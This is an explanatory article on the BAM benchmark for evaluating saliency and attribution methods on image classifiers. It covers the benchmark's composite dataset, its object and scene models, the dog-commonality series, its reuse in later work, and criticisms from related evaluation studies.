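# The BAM benchmark: testing saliency methods with objects pasted onto scenes

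## What problem was BAM built to solve?

BAM, short for Benchmarking Attribution Methods, is a benchmark for checking explanations of image classifiers. Yang and Kim (2019), then at Google Brain, introduced it in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. It consists of composite photographs, neural networks trained on them, and three scores. The explanations it checks give each part of a picture a number for how much that part mattered to the network's answer. By 2019 researchers had many ways to compute these numbers but no good way to tell which were right.

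An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list of classes. Usually, the network computes a score S_c for every class c and picks the class with the highest score, as *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes. The network learns how to turn pixels into scores from labelled examples, rather than following a rule that someone wrote, so a correct answer doesn't show what the network relied on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. If the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, the network can do well by relying on the stamp. Anyone who suspects this can compare predictions with and without the stamp, but they can't run the same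 test for an artefact they haven't thought of.

Attribution methods are supposed to help here. They score each input feature, such as a pixel, by its importance to a model's output. These scores are called attributions, and for a picture they form a saliency map (or heatmap), an image of the same shape that is bright where the scores are high. If the map is right, a doctor who sees the corner of the X-ray light up has a reason to distrust the detector.

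### The methods that BAM tests

The simplest of these saliency methods is the vanilla gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it to draw saliency maps for single images. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, ∂S_c/∂x, so a pixel rates highly if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. These maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds a little random noise to each of many copies of the picture and averages the resulting maps.

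A derivative can also miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x accounts for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, usually a black image for pictures. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by x − x′. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, exactly the change in output. For networks in general, the attributions sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property the paper calls completeness. BAM includes integrated gradients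 both alone and combined with SmoothGrad's averaging.

Gradient times input, a related method that takes less computation, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that where black has the value 0, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the network does, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

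*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, but discards negative values each time it passes a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input). This produces crisp, detailed maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016) introduced a coarser method of the same name. It takes the small feature maps from a network's last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two methods' maps pixel by pixel to combine the location from Grad-CAM with the detail from guided backpropagation.

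*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which scores concepts for a whole class rather than pixels in a single picture, as a saliency map does. A user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activations on those pictures from its activations on random ones, which gives a direction that represents stripes inside the network. The TCAV score of stripes for the class "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the zebra score.

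Been Kim is an author of both SmoothGrad and TCAV as well as of BAM, so the benchmark partly grades its makers' own work.

### Why a sensible-looking map can be wrong

Smilkov and colleagues had little choice but to compare SmoothGrad with its rivals by eye, because they had no ground truth, meaning knowledge of what a model relies on that doesn't come from an attribution method. One of their criteria was whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. But a person looking at a picture of a bird already knows where the bird is, so a map that traces the bird will look right to them whether or not the network relied on the bird. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had warned that a heatmap represents the classifier's view, which can depend on the context or even on something missing from the picture.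 Zhou and colleagues call agreement with human judgement "plausibility" and agreement with the model "faithfulness", and hold that matching human judgement is evidence only of plausibility.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrated the gap with an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some popular saliency maps and highlighted parts of the picture that seemed relevant to the class.

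An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests how badly this can mislead people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. In some versions of the data, the caption was often wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their answers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. The study was small, with three classes and two methods, and some of the errors may be due to the workers rather than the maps. Yang and Kim regard it as the closest forerunner of BAM, but say it lacks a numerical score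 for grading the maps directly.

### Randomising weights and deleting pixels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't need a person to judge the maps. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a standard image classifier, in 17 steps, starting from the output end, and measured how similar the maps stayed. Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly did, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird in the test picture survived several steps, while the pattern of positive and negative values broke up almost at once. They also compared networks trained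 on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, and the outline of the input again persisted in the maps of several methods.

Failing this test is serious, because a map that ignores the weights cannot help anyone find out what the weights do. Passing it means much less, because the test checks only that the map changes, not whether the change is correct. It also compares the trained network with one that has random weights, which is about as different as a network can be. A procedure that scrambled its map whenever the weights changed would pass easily. The failures are also open to some dispute, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a version of the test with purpose-built tasks. Researchers still use the original test, for instance on a newer type of network in *Disentangling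 Visual Transformers* (2025).

Deletion tests try to measure correctness more directly. Samek and colleagues rank the regions of an image by their attributions, replace them with random values one 9-by-9-pixel square at a time, starting with the highest-rated, and record how fast the class score falls. They stop after 100 squares, about 16% of the image. A better map should make the score fall faster. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images could look unnatural, so the score might drop simply because they are unlike the network's training images. Such inputs are now called out-of-distribution, and the network's behaviour on them may be unreliable.

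In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large that effect can be. They blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Network | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean pictures | Clean | 76.68% |
| Trained on clean pictures | 90% of pixels blanked | 0.5% |
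| Retrained on blanked pictures | 90% of pixels blanked | 63.53% |

The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently still held most of the useful information. The near-total collapse without retraining came mainly from the damage to the image, but in a deletion test it would have counted as evidence that the deleted pixels were important.

Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the top-rated pixels from every training and test picture and trains new networks from scratch. They first tried it on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information, using a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but when they retrained, it held until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained. On real photographs, many popular attribution methods did no better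 than a random ranking of the pixels.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is different from the network the map explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. Suppose a model relies entirely on feature x₁, and a map correctly shows this. If x₁ is deleted and the model is retrained, the new model may reach the same accuracy using another feature, x₂, so the test rejects a correct map. Hooker and colleagues reply that when accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels very probably informed the original model too, and that deleting different fractions of the pixels should reveal redundant features. The reply seems sound when accuracy falls, but it is weaker when accuracy stays the same, which is the case Zhou and colleagues describe. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, with 540 modified datasets in the original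 study, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in its scores linked to blurriness.

### From absolute to relative importance

Yang and Kim wanted a test that would run on the original network, with pictures of the kind it was trained on. Nobody knows exactly how important any feature is to a real network, so they could not catch a faulty map by finding a feature that the network ignores and checking that its attribution is zero. But an experimenter can choose the training data to make a feature matter more to one model than to another. Yang and Kim call this relative feature importance, and they based the benchmark on it.

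In their example, someone pastes a grey square into every training picture, whatever its class. The square carries no information about the class, because a picture that contains it is as likely to show a bedroom as a corn field, but the part of the scene it covers might have carried some. A network trained on these pictures should therefore rely less on the square than on the scene pixels it covers, and a saliency map that rates the square higher is wrong. We can conclude this without knowing how much either one matters.

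If the square is replaced with a dog, and none of the original pictures contains anything like one, the dog is just as uninformative as the square was. Wrongly highlighting the dog does more harm, though. Most people would dismiss a highlighted grey square as a glitch, but they recognise a dog and may well conclude that the network used it.

How much the dog matters depends on the labels a network learns. BAM trains two networks on the same composite pictures: the object model names the pasted object, and the scene model names the scene. The dog's pixels should matter a great deal to the object model and little to the scene model, so a saliency method should give them higher attribution in the object model. Having this prediction makes the test more specific, and the comparison is subtler than one between a trained network and a random one because both networks have learned a real task. The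 networks need training only once, no matter how many methods are tested. Yang and Kim present BAM as a cheap check to run before more expensive studies with people.

BAM also tests for only one kind of error, the false positive, in which an explanation gives high importance to a feature that matters less to the model. If the cancer detector relied on the timestamp, a map that highlighted the lungs would contain a false positive. A map that did not highlight the timestamp would contain a false negative, because it would give low importance to a feature the model relies on. BAM does not test for false negatives, so a method could score well on it and still miss the timestamp.

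## How are the images and models made?

BAM's images combine photographs from two existing collections. COCO has everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined each object, and MiniPlaces has photographs of places, sorted by type. Yang and Kim took ten kinds of object from COCO, including dogs, trucks and zebras, and ten kinds of scene from MiniPlaces, including bedrooms, bowling alleys and bamboo forests.

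To make a picture of a dog in a bedroom, Yang and Kim's script cuts the dog out of a COCO photograph along its outline, scales it to between a third and a half of the size of the bedroom photograph, and pastes it at a random position. MiniPlaces images measure 128 by 128 pixels, according to *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), which repeated the procedure on a larger scale. The scaling probably refers to length, in which case the dog is about 43 to 64 pixels long and covers at most a quarter of the picture. Because the position is random, the dog may end up near the ceiling. Yang and Kim accept that some of the pictures look unnatural, since the object only serves to mark out a region of the image. The networks are also trained on pictures like these, so the composites are not out-of-distribution for them.

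The dataset has 100,000 pictures, 1,000 for each of the 100 pairings of ten objects with ten scenes. Each picture has an object label and a scene label, such as "dog" and "bedroom" for a dog in a bedroom. One copy of the dataset uses the object labels and the other uses the scene labels. The object model, f_o, learns from the first copy and the scene model, f_s, from the second.

The most important feature of the design is that every object appears equally often in every scene. Of the 10,000 pictures that contain a dog, 1,000 show a bedroom, so the probability of a bedroom given a dog is 1/10, the same as the probability of a bedroom overall. The object therefore gives no information about the scene, and vice versa. In ordinary photographs, dogs appear more often in bedrooms than in bowling alleys, so a network that had to name the room could use the dog as a clue.

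### Common features and commonality

Yang and Kim also made two other versions of the dataset, one with only the scenes and one with only the objects on a plain grey background. They used both to check how well each model does without the part of the image it isn't supposed to need. The scene-only images also contain the pixels that the dog would have covered, so a saliency method's scores for the same region can be compared with and without the dog.

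A third variant changes how informative the dog is. Yang and Kim define a common feature (CF) as a set of meaningful pixels, such as a dog, that appears throughout one or more classes. Its commonality, k, is the share of classes in which it appears. They built ten training sets of 10,000 pictures each, all labeled by scene. In the first set, one of the ten scene classes has dogs in its pictures, so k = 0.1. In the second, two classes do, and so on up to the tenth, where all ten do and k = 1.0. Classes without dogs have no pasted objects.

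Suppose bedroom is the first class to have dogs. If k = 0.1, only bedrooms have dogs, so any picture with a dog is a bedroom. If k = 0.2, a picture with a dog has a 50% chance of being a bedroom, and if k = 0.5, the chance is 20%. In general, the chance is 1/(10k), which falls to 10% at k = 1.0, no better than a guess. The higher k is in the training set, the less useful the dog is to the network for identifying a bedroom, and the less importance a saliency method should give the dog.

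This ordering holds only for classes that contain the dog. At k = 0.9, only one class lacks the dog, so a missing dog identifies that class as surely as a dog identifies the bedroom at k = 0.1. The ordering also describes how useful the dog could be, not how much a network uses it. Even at k = 0.1, a network could learn to recognise the bedroom by its bed and ignore the dog. Yang and Kim therefore measured how much accuracy each network lost when they removed the dog.

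The main dataset fits the same definition with k = 1 if the common feature is any pasted object, not specifically a dog. Every picture in every scene class has a pasted object, but only a tenth have a dog. For the object model, the common feature is the scene.

### The trained networks

All the networks are ResNet-50s, a standard type of image classifier with 50 layers. Yang and Kim started with a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it by training all of its layers further on the BAM pictures. They used a randomly chosen 90% of the pictures for training and the remaining 10% for testing. They trained each network on a single graphics processor.

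The object model and the scene model have the same architecture and starting weights, and are trained on the same pictures. Apart from chance variation in training, only the labels differ, so a difference between their saliency maps should come from what the models learned from the labels.

One drawback of starting from ImageNet is that its photographs include many dogs, so the scene model probably began with some ability to detect them. It had to learn to ignore them, and the training procedure doesn't guarantee that it did so completely. Yang and Kim also trained only one network for each of the ten values of k, so a small difference between neighbouring networks in the series could be due to chance. Repeated training runs would have shown how large such chance differences tend to be.

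### What the release contains

The *BAM* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes 13 trained networks: the object model, the scene model, a model trained on scenes alone, and the ten from the dog series. It also lists six sets of images.

| Contents | Labels | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on scenes | Object | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| The same pictures | Scene | 90,000 | 10,000 |
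| Scenes alone | Scene | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Dogs in bedrooms | Bedroom | None | 200 |
| Bamboo forests alone | Bamboo forest | None | 100 |
| Bamboo forests with a dog patch that barely affects the model's output | Bamboo forest | None | 100 |

For the test pictures with pasted objects, the release includes a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object, and a file with the corners of the box around it. Anyone with a new saliency method can therefore average its scores over the pixels of, for example, a dog pasted into a bedroom, without having to outline the dog themselves.

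The 200 images of dogs in bedrooms are for comparing the networks in the dog series. In the first version of Yang and Kim's paper, the class that has the dog from the start is bamboo forest, so the text and the files don't quite match. The list also omits the objects on grey and the training pictures for the dog series. Anyone retraining those ten networks, for instance to find out how much they vary by chance, might have to rebuild the training pictures first.

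### From BIM to BAM

Yang and Kim released the benchmark in July 2019 under the name BIM, for Benchmark Interpretability Methods. Their paper was then called *BIM: Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Interpretability Methods with Ground Truth*. They later revised and renamed the paper, changing "Ground Truth" in the title to "Relative Feature Importance". PyPI's *BIM* page still describes an earlier package with the same image sets.

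The new title is more modest. In the first version, they called a feature that appears in every class unimportant to the model, and said that its attribution should ideally be close to zero. The revised argument requires only that the feature matter less than something else does. Whether this still counts as ground truth depends on how strictly one uses the term. *XAI-Units* (2025), which introduces a newer set of tests for attribution methods, classifies BAM as having synthetic data but no ground truth.

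The revised paper carries a note that it was under review for AISTATS 2020, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. It doesn't seem to have appeared there, at another conference or in a journal, and the package's instructions list the preprint as the work to cite. The paper may therefore not have passed peer review, though anyone can check the construction by inspecting the files.

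### Running it today

The installable package contains only a few kilobytes of code. Separate scripts download the trained networks and the COCO and MiniPlaces datasets, then assemble the composite images on the user's computer. Another command computes a chosen score. The example in the instructions uses ten randomly selected images, which is enough to check that the software works but far too few to draw conclusions from. Yang and Kim used 10,000 images to compare the object and scene models.

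The software's age now makes it difficult to use. PyPI has a single release, version 0.1, whose ready-built file is for Python 2, which the language's developers stopped supporting in 2020. A source archive is also available, so a programmer could either recreate an old Python 2 environment or update the scripts. Updating them is probably better for testing recent attribution methods. The networks are in TensorFlow's SavedModel format. The PyPI page has a disclaimer that BAM is not an officially supported Google product.

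The images should stay usable for longer than the code, because a composite image and its mask can be used with any software. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) lists the repository's licence as Apache 2, which is permissive, but that doesn't change the terms on the photographs. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports that only 19,470 of the 118,287 training images in the 2017 edition of COCO carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Anyone who wants to redistribute the composites would therefore need to check where each one came from.

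### Who has reused the images

BAM's pictures can also be used with networks other than the original ones. To test a method that combines integrated gradients with TCAV, Schrouff and colleagues, including Been Kim, fine-tuned new object and scene models on the 90,000 training pictures. They used both ResNet-50 and a more recent architecture, EfficientNet-B3. Each new pair of models needs to be checked to confirm that it relies on the right pixels.

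*Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) describes SITE, a classifier that produces its own explanations. Its developers trained it under both labellings, expecting the highlights to fall on the object when the labels named objects and on the scene when they named scenes. Most of the methods they compared looked reasonable on the example they show, but this is a judgement by eye, which BAM's scores were meant to replace. Their expectation also goes further than relative importance can support, since knowing that the dog matters more to one model than to another doesn't tell us exactly where either map should be bright.

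*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* extended the method to all 80 of COCO's object classes and all 100 scene classes in MiniPlaces, under the name eBAM. Many of the cut-outs were tiny, unrecognisable fragments, presumably because the rest of the object was hidden or outside the frame. To remove these, the researchers placed each cut-out on a black background and ran an object detector on it. After filtering both objects and scenes, they had 378,830 pictures for evaluation.

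BAM's own pictures come from the same source and may include similar fragments. These would probably distort its scores only a little, because the scores use only pictures that the models classify correctly, and an object model is unlikely to identify a dog from a scrap of fur. A scrap of fur on a bedroom wall is also as uninformative about the scene as a whole dog. But a highlighted scrap is less likely to mislead a person than a highlighted dog, and Yang and Kim chose recognisable objects because they could mislead people.

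The reuse furthest from BAM's original purpose is in fairness research. In *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, David, Liu and Fong (2020) wanted to train networks that don't rely on attributes such as gender, so they needed data in which they could control the amount of bias. They used BAM's scenes with two of its objects, trucks and zebras, to represent the two values of an attribute. In a neutral class, half the pictures had a truck and half had a zebra. In a biased class such as bowling alleys, they varied the share of trucks from 0 to 100%.

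They then compared how often a network recognised a bowling alley with a truck in it and one with a zebra in it. With ordinary training, the gap between the two rates was small when the objects were equally common and grew sharply as the split became more uneven. Their remedy represents "truck or zebra" as a direction in the network's internal activations, much as TCAV represents stripes. It then trains the network to keep that direction at right angles to the directions for the scene classes. This narrowed the gap about as well as an established debiasing technique, but was less effective when seven of the ten classes had the same extreme imbalance.

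David and colleagues also found that the measured bias shrank as they gave more classes the same uneven split, and almost disappeared when all ten classes shared it. By then a truck was equally common in every class, so its presence didn't help identify the scene, which is the situation Yang and Kim describe as k = 1. This result supports the reasoning behind commonality, and it comes from David and colleagues' own networks, which they trained for a different purpose. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a catalogue of more than 200 datasets, lists their study as BAM's use in fairness research.

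No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used BAM's pictures. *XAI-Units* mentions the benchmark but supplies its own data and models. Researchers still paste COCO objects onto controlled backgrounds, though. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, a November 2026 study of how much a difficult background lowers a classifier's accuracy, uses new composites made from 800 objects and 800 backgrounds, each taken from a different photograph. No background includes any pixel from an annotated object.

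## Do we know which pixels each model relies on?

In BAM's balanced design, neither the pasted object nor the scene helps identify the other, but a network trained on these images might still respond to the uninformative part. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth: the features responsible for the correct label, and the features that influence a model's prediction. A saliency map should show what influences the prediction, so BAM needs evidence about its networks as well as its data.

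Yang and Kim looked for evidence of which pixels each model relies on by removing the object or the scene from the test pictures and measuring the model's accuracy again. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Test pictures | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on scenes | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Objects on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scenes alone | 9.7% | 95.5% |

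We learn little about the networks from the two results near 10%. A picture of a dog on grey contains no trace of the original bedroom, so any network could only guess the room. The results do help rule out an accidental clue. If the pasting script had used a separate small set of dog photographs for bedrooms, for instance, the scene model could have learned to recognise those dogs and would have scored above 10%.

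The accuracy on the full composites is better evidence. A network that used only the scene would name about 10% of the objects correctly. The object model gets 91.1% right, so it must use the object. By the same reasoning, the scene model must use the scene to reach 94.0%.

It is harder to show that each model ignores the part it doesn't need. The object model does slightly better when the scene is grey, so the scenes must sometimes have caused errors. With 10,000 test pictures, a gap of two points is too large to be due to chance. The scene model gains 1.5 points without the object, but this could be because the object no longer interferes or because the scene pixels under it are visible again.

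Yang and Kim conclude that the object matters less to the scene model than the part of the scene it covers. This follows if "matters" means "helps the model reach the right label". If it means any influence on the output, a dog that pushes the model toward a wrong label could matter a good deal. Yang and Kim seem to intend the narrower meaning, since they discard negative attributions before they score a map.

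The BAM paper also reports how often removing the unneeded part of a picture made a model more confident in its answer. Its table gives 86.7% of pictures for the object model and 79.5% for the scene model, though its text gives 86.7% for the scene model, probably by mistake. Confidence reportedly stayed about the same in the remaining pictures. So for roughly one picture in five, there is no sign that the covered scene pixels mattered more to the scene model than the object did. This is a minor problem for an average over many pictures, but a more serious one for the input dependence rate, which counts pictures one at a time.

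### The dog series

Yang and Kim tested the ten networks with different commonalities on pictures of bamboo forest, the class that has dogs in all ten training sets. They measured accuracy with the dog in place and with the dog removed.

| Commonality k | Chance of bamboo forest, given a dog | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 97% | 78% | 19 |
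| 0.2 | 50% | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 14% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim write that the drop in accuracy generally decreases as k increases, but nearly all of the decrease comes between k = 0.6 and k = 0.7. Up to k = 0.6, removing the dog lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 points, with no clear trend. From k = 0.7, the drop almost disappears. The dog's value as a clue halves between k = 0.1 and k = 0.2, even though the drop in accuracy grows slightly there, and it hardly changes between k = 0.6 and k = 0.7.

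The differences among the first six networks may be noise. Each training set in the series comes from 10,000 pictures, so if Yang and Kim held out a tenth of them, as they did elsewhere, they had about 100 test pictures of bamboo forest. An accuracy of 78% on 100 pictures has a standard error of about four points. Noise of that size is very unlikely to produce a large drop in all of the first six networks and none in the last four, so the difference between the two groups is probably real.

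One possible explanation is that the seventh class to receive dogs looked a lot like bamboo forest. Until then, the network would have used the dog to tell the two classes apart, and would often have mistaken a bamboo forest without a dog for the other class. Once both classes had dogs, it would have had to learn the difference from the scenery. Yang and Kim don't report which classes the networks confused, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the dog's importance depends more on which classes share it than on how many do, so k is a poor measure of it.

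Either way, we can use the series to compare two groups of networks but not to rank all ten. If a method gives the dog the same importance at k = 0.2 and k = 0.5, we can't show that it is wrong. Yang and Kim partly allow for this by comparing each method's scores with the measured drops as well as with k.

### Objections to the checks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, object that benchmarks like BAM assume a network cannot learn to use an irrelevant object. They argue that a rigorous study shouldn't assume that a network makes inferences the way people do. If the scene model had learned to respond to dogs, BAM would penalize a map for correctly highlighting the dog.

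The accuracy checks partly answer this, because Yang and Kim measured what happens without the object. Their revised argument also doesn't require the object's attribution to be zero, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the expectation that way. But accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest score, so the dog could shift the scores in every picture without affecting accuracy.

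Zhang, Chen and colleagues prefer to compare maps against Shapley values, which come from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the network's output changes when the pixel is added to partly masked copies of the picture, each with a different set of other pixels visible. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a photograph, so they estimate an average for the pixels that a map rates highest or lowest. Their test works on any network and needs no special dataset, but it assumes that Shapley values are the right definition of importance. The masking also brings back the out-of-distribution inputs that Yang and Kim wanted to avoid.

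Zhou and colleagues criticise the checks for using out-of-distribution pictures. A network might do badly on an object over grey because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the scene is missing. Even an ordinary photograph of a bedroom is slightly unfamiliar to a network whose training pictures all had an object pasted in. But unfamiliarity should lower accuracy, and the scene model still reached 95.5% on scenes alone. The missing information is enough to explain the low results. The best evidence that each model uses its own part of the picture comes from the composites, which are not out-of-distribution.

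The objection is stronger for the dog series, because the training images never included a bamboo forest without a dog. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain part of the drop up to k = 0.6. But the training images also lacked such scenes from k = 0.7 onwards, where accuracy held.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that cropping a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the background still shows what the missing object was. They say that Yang and Kim use a similar procedure, but the warning doesn't apply when Yang and Kim remove objects, because they use the original scene from before they pasted the dog, which has no hole. Greying out the scene does preserve the dog's outline, but that outline gives no information about the room.

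The point about outlines is more relevant to the saliency maps. In a composite, the scene pixels just outside the dog help to define its edge, and the object model may use that edge. A map that highlights a thin band around the dog could therefore be right, but BAM averages only the pixels inside the mask, so the band does not affect the score. The image tests in *XAI-Units* allow for this by adding a contour, three pixels wide by default, to the region that counts as correct.

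Zhou and colleagues also object that a network may ignore a good clue, such as the dog at k = 0.1. They tested this on a similar benchmark that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020, in which dogs and birds always appeared on particular backgrounds. A network trained on it did well with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so the design of the data couldn't show which of the two a map should highlight.

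In BAM, the 19-point drop suggests that the network used the dog at k = 0.1. But it also recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without a dog. So the dog wasn't necessary in most pictures, and a map that gave it little importance might be right. The main pair of models doesn't have this problem because of the balanced pairing of objects and scenes.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a missing object can also be a clue. At k = 0.9, a missing dog identifies the one class without dogs, so a correct map for that class might have to highlight places where a dog could have been. The network evidently didn't rely heavily on this clue, because it recognised 93% of bamboo forests without dogs instead of assigning them to the dogless class.

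The main object model could have a similar shortcut. It might detect nine of the ten objects and predict "truck" when it finds none of them. The evidence for a truck would then be spread across the whole picture. The accuracy checks can't detect this, because a network that predicts "truck" for every empty scene also scores about 10% on scenes alone. Counting the labels that the object model predicts for empty scenes would reveal it. The shortcut could affect only one class in ten, though, so it wouldn't change BAM's averages much.

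### Making one region necessary

Zhou and colleagues' own method weakens every clue to the label except the one they add. In a task with two labels, they keep each picture's label with probability r and otherwise flip it. With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so nothing in the original picture predicts them. They then alter the pictures according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to all the positive ones. A network can then do better than 50% only by using the watermark.

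Even with only 20 test pictures, a network that ignored the watermark would get 19 or more right about once in 50,000 attempts, so an accuracy of 95% is strong evidence that the network uses it. With r = 0.8, a network could reach 80% accuracy from the original content alone, so only a higher accuracy would show that it uses the watermark.

BAM's balanced pairing has much the same effect as the coin tosses because it leaves each model only one useful part of the picture. Zhou and colleagues don't mention this similarity, but it means their complaint that a network could succeed by using something else doesn't apply to the main pair of models.

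Because a network can also use the absence of a clue, they widen the region that counts as correct to a joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the alterations could have changed. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark in the top tenth and negative ones in the bottom tenth. A network could label a picture negative because the top has no watermark. If its map for that picture puts 50% of the attribution at the top, 30% at the bottom and 20% elsewhere, the map scores 30% when only the visible watermark counts and 80% when the joint region does. A perfect map would score 100%, and a uniform one would score 20%, the region's share of the picture.

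This standard wouldn't work for BAM because the objects are pasted at random positions, so the joint region would cover almost the whole image and nearly every map would pass. Zhou and colleagues' watermark also moves, but only within a fixed rectangle. BAM's comparison of two models on the same region is less strict and doesn't require every relevant pixel to be inside the mask.

Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of eight bird species, in four pairs that a network often confused. They used five alterations: a watermark, blurring, dimming, a colour shift and noise. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 from random weights, so that nothing carried over from ImageNet, and computed maps for the 70% that passed 95% accuracy.

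They tested vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, plus LIME and SHAP, which BAM doesn't include. LIME fits a simple linear model that relates patches of the picture to the network's output, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. None of the five consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the joint region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution there when the region covered 40% of the picture. Unlike BAM, this test also detects false negatives, because a map scores lower if it gives the region too little attribution.

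The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which could mislead anyone trying to understand a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks through training, expecting the region's share of attribution to rise with accuracy. The share rose most consistently for SHAP with watermarks, while the trend for other combinations was slight or noisy. Making the alterations more visible had no consistent effect, except that SHAP was better at finding larger watermarks, which is unfortunate because people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

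In another experiment, they raised r from 0.5 to 1.0, which made the bird itself increasingly useful. For a nearly perfect network, Shapley values imply that the altered region should get at least 1.5 − r of the attribution, which is all of it at r = 0.5, at least 70% at r = 0.8, and at least half at r = 1.0. Many of the maps gave it less. This is weaker evidence against the maps than the results at r = 0.5, because it depends on accepting Shapley values as the definition of importance.

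### Building the network by hand

Random labels guarantee that an accurate network uses something in a region, but they don't show which pixels it uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures using only the objects at the edge. A map that left the centre dark would have been correct, but it would fail a test that expected the objects in both places to be highlighted. Similarly, BAM's object model might recognise a dog by its head alone. A correct map would then have a lower average over the whole dog than a map that wrongly highlighted all of it.

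Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a network's weights themselves. Their main network names the most common of several target colours in a picture. One part outputs 1 for each pixel that exactly matches a target colour and 0 for any other, and the next adds up the matches for each colour. Every pixel of a target colour therefore has the same amount of influence, and the background has none. DeepSHAP, a variant of SHAP, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive values and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour.

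*XAI-Units* applies the same idea to a collection of small networks, each with one type of behaviour, that take rows of numbers as input. The simplest computes a weighted sum. With weights of 2 and −1 and inputs of 3 and 4, the contributions are 6 and −4, and the output is 2. All the methods did well on this network.

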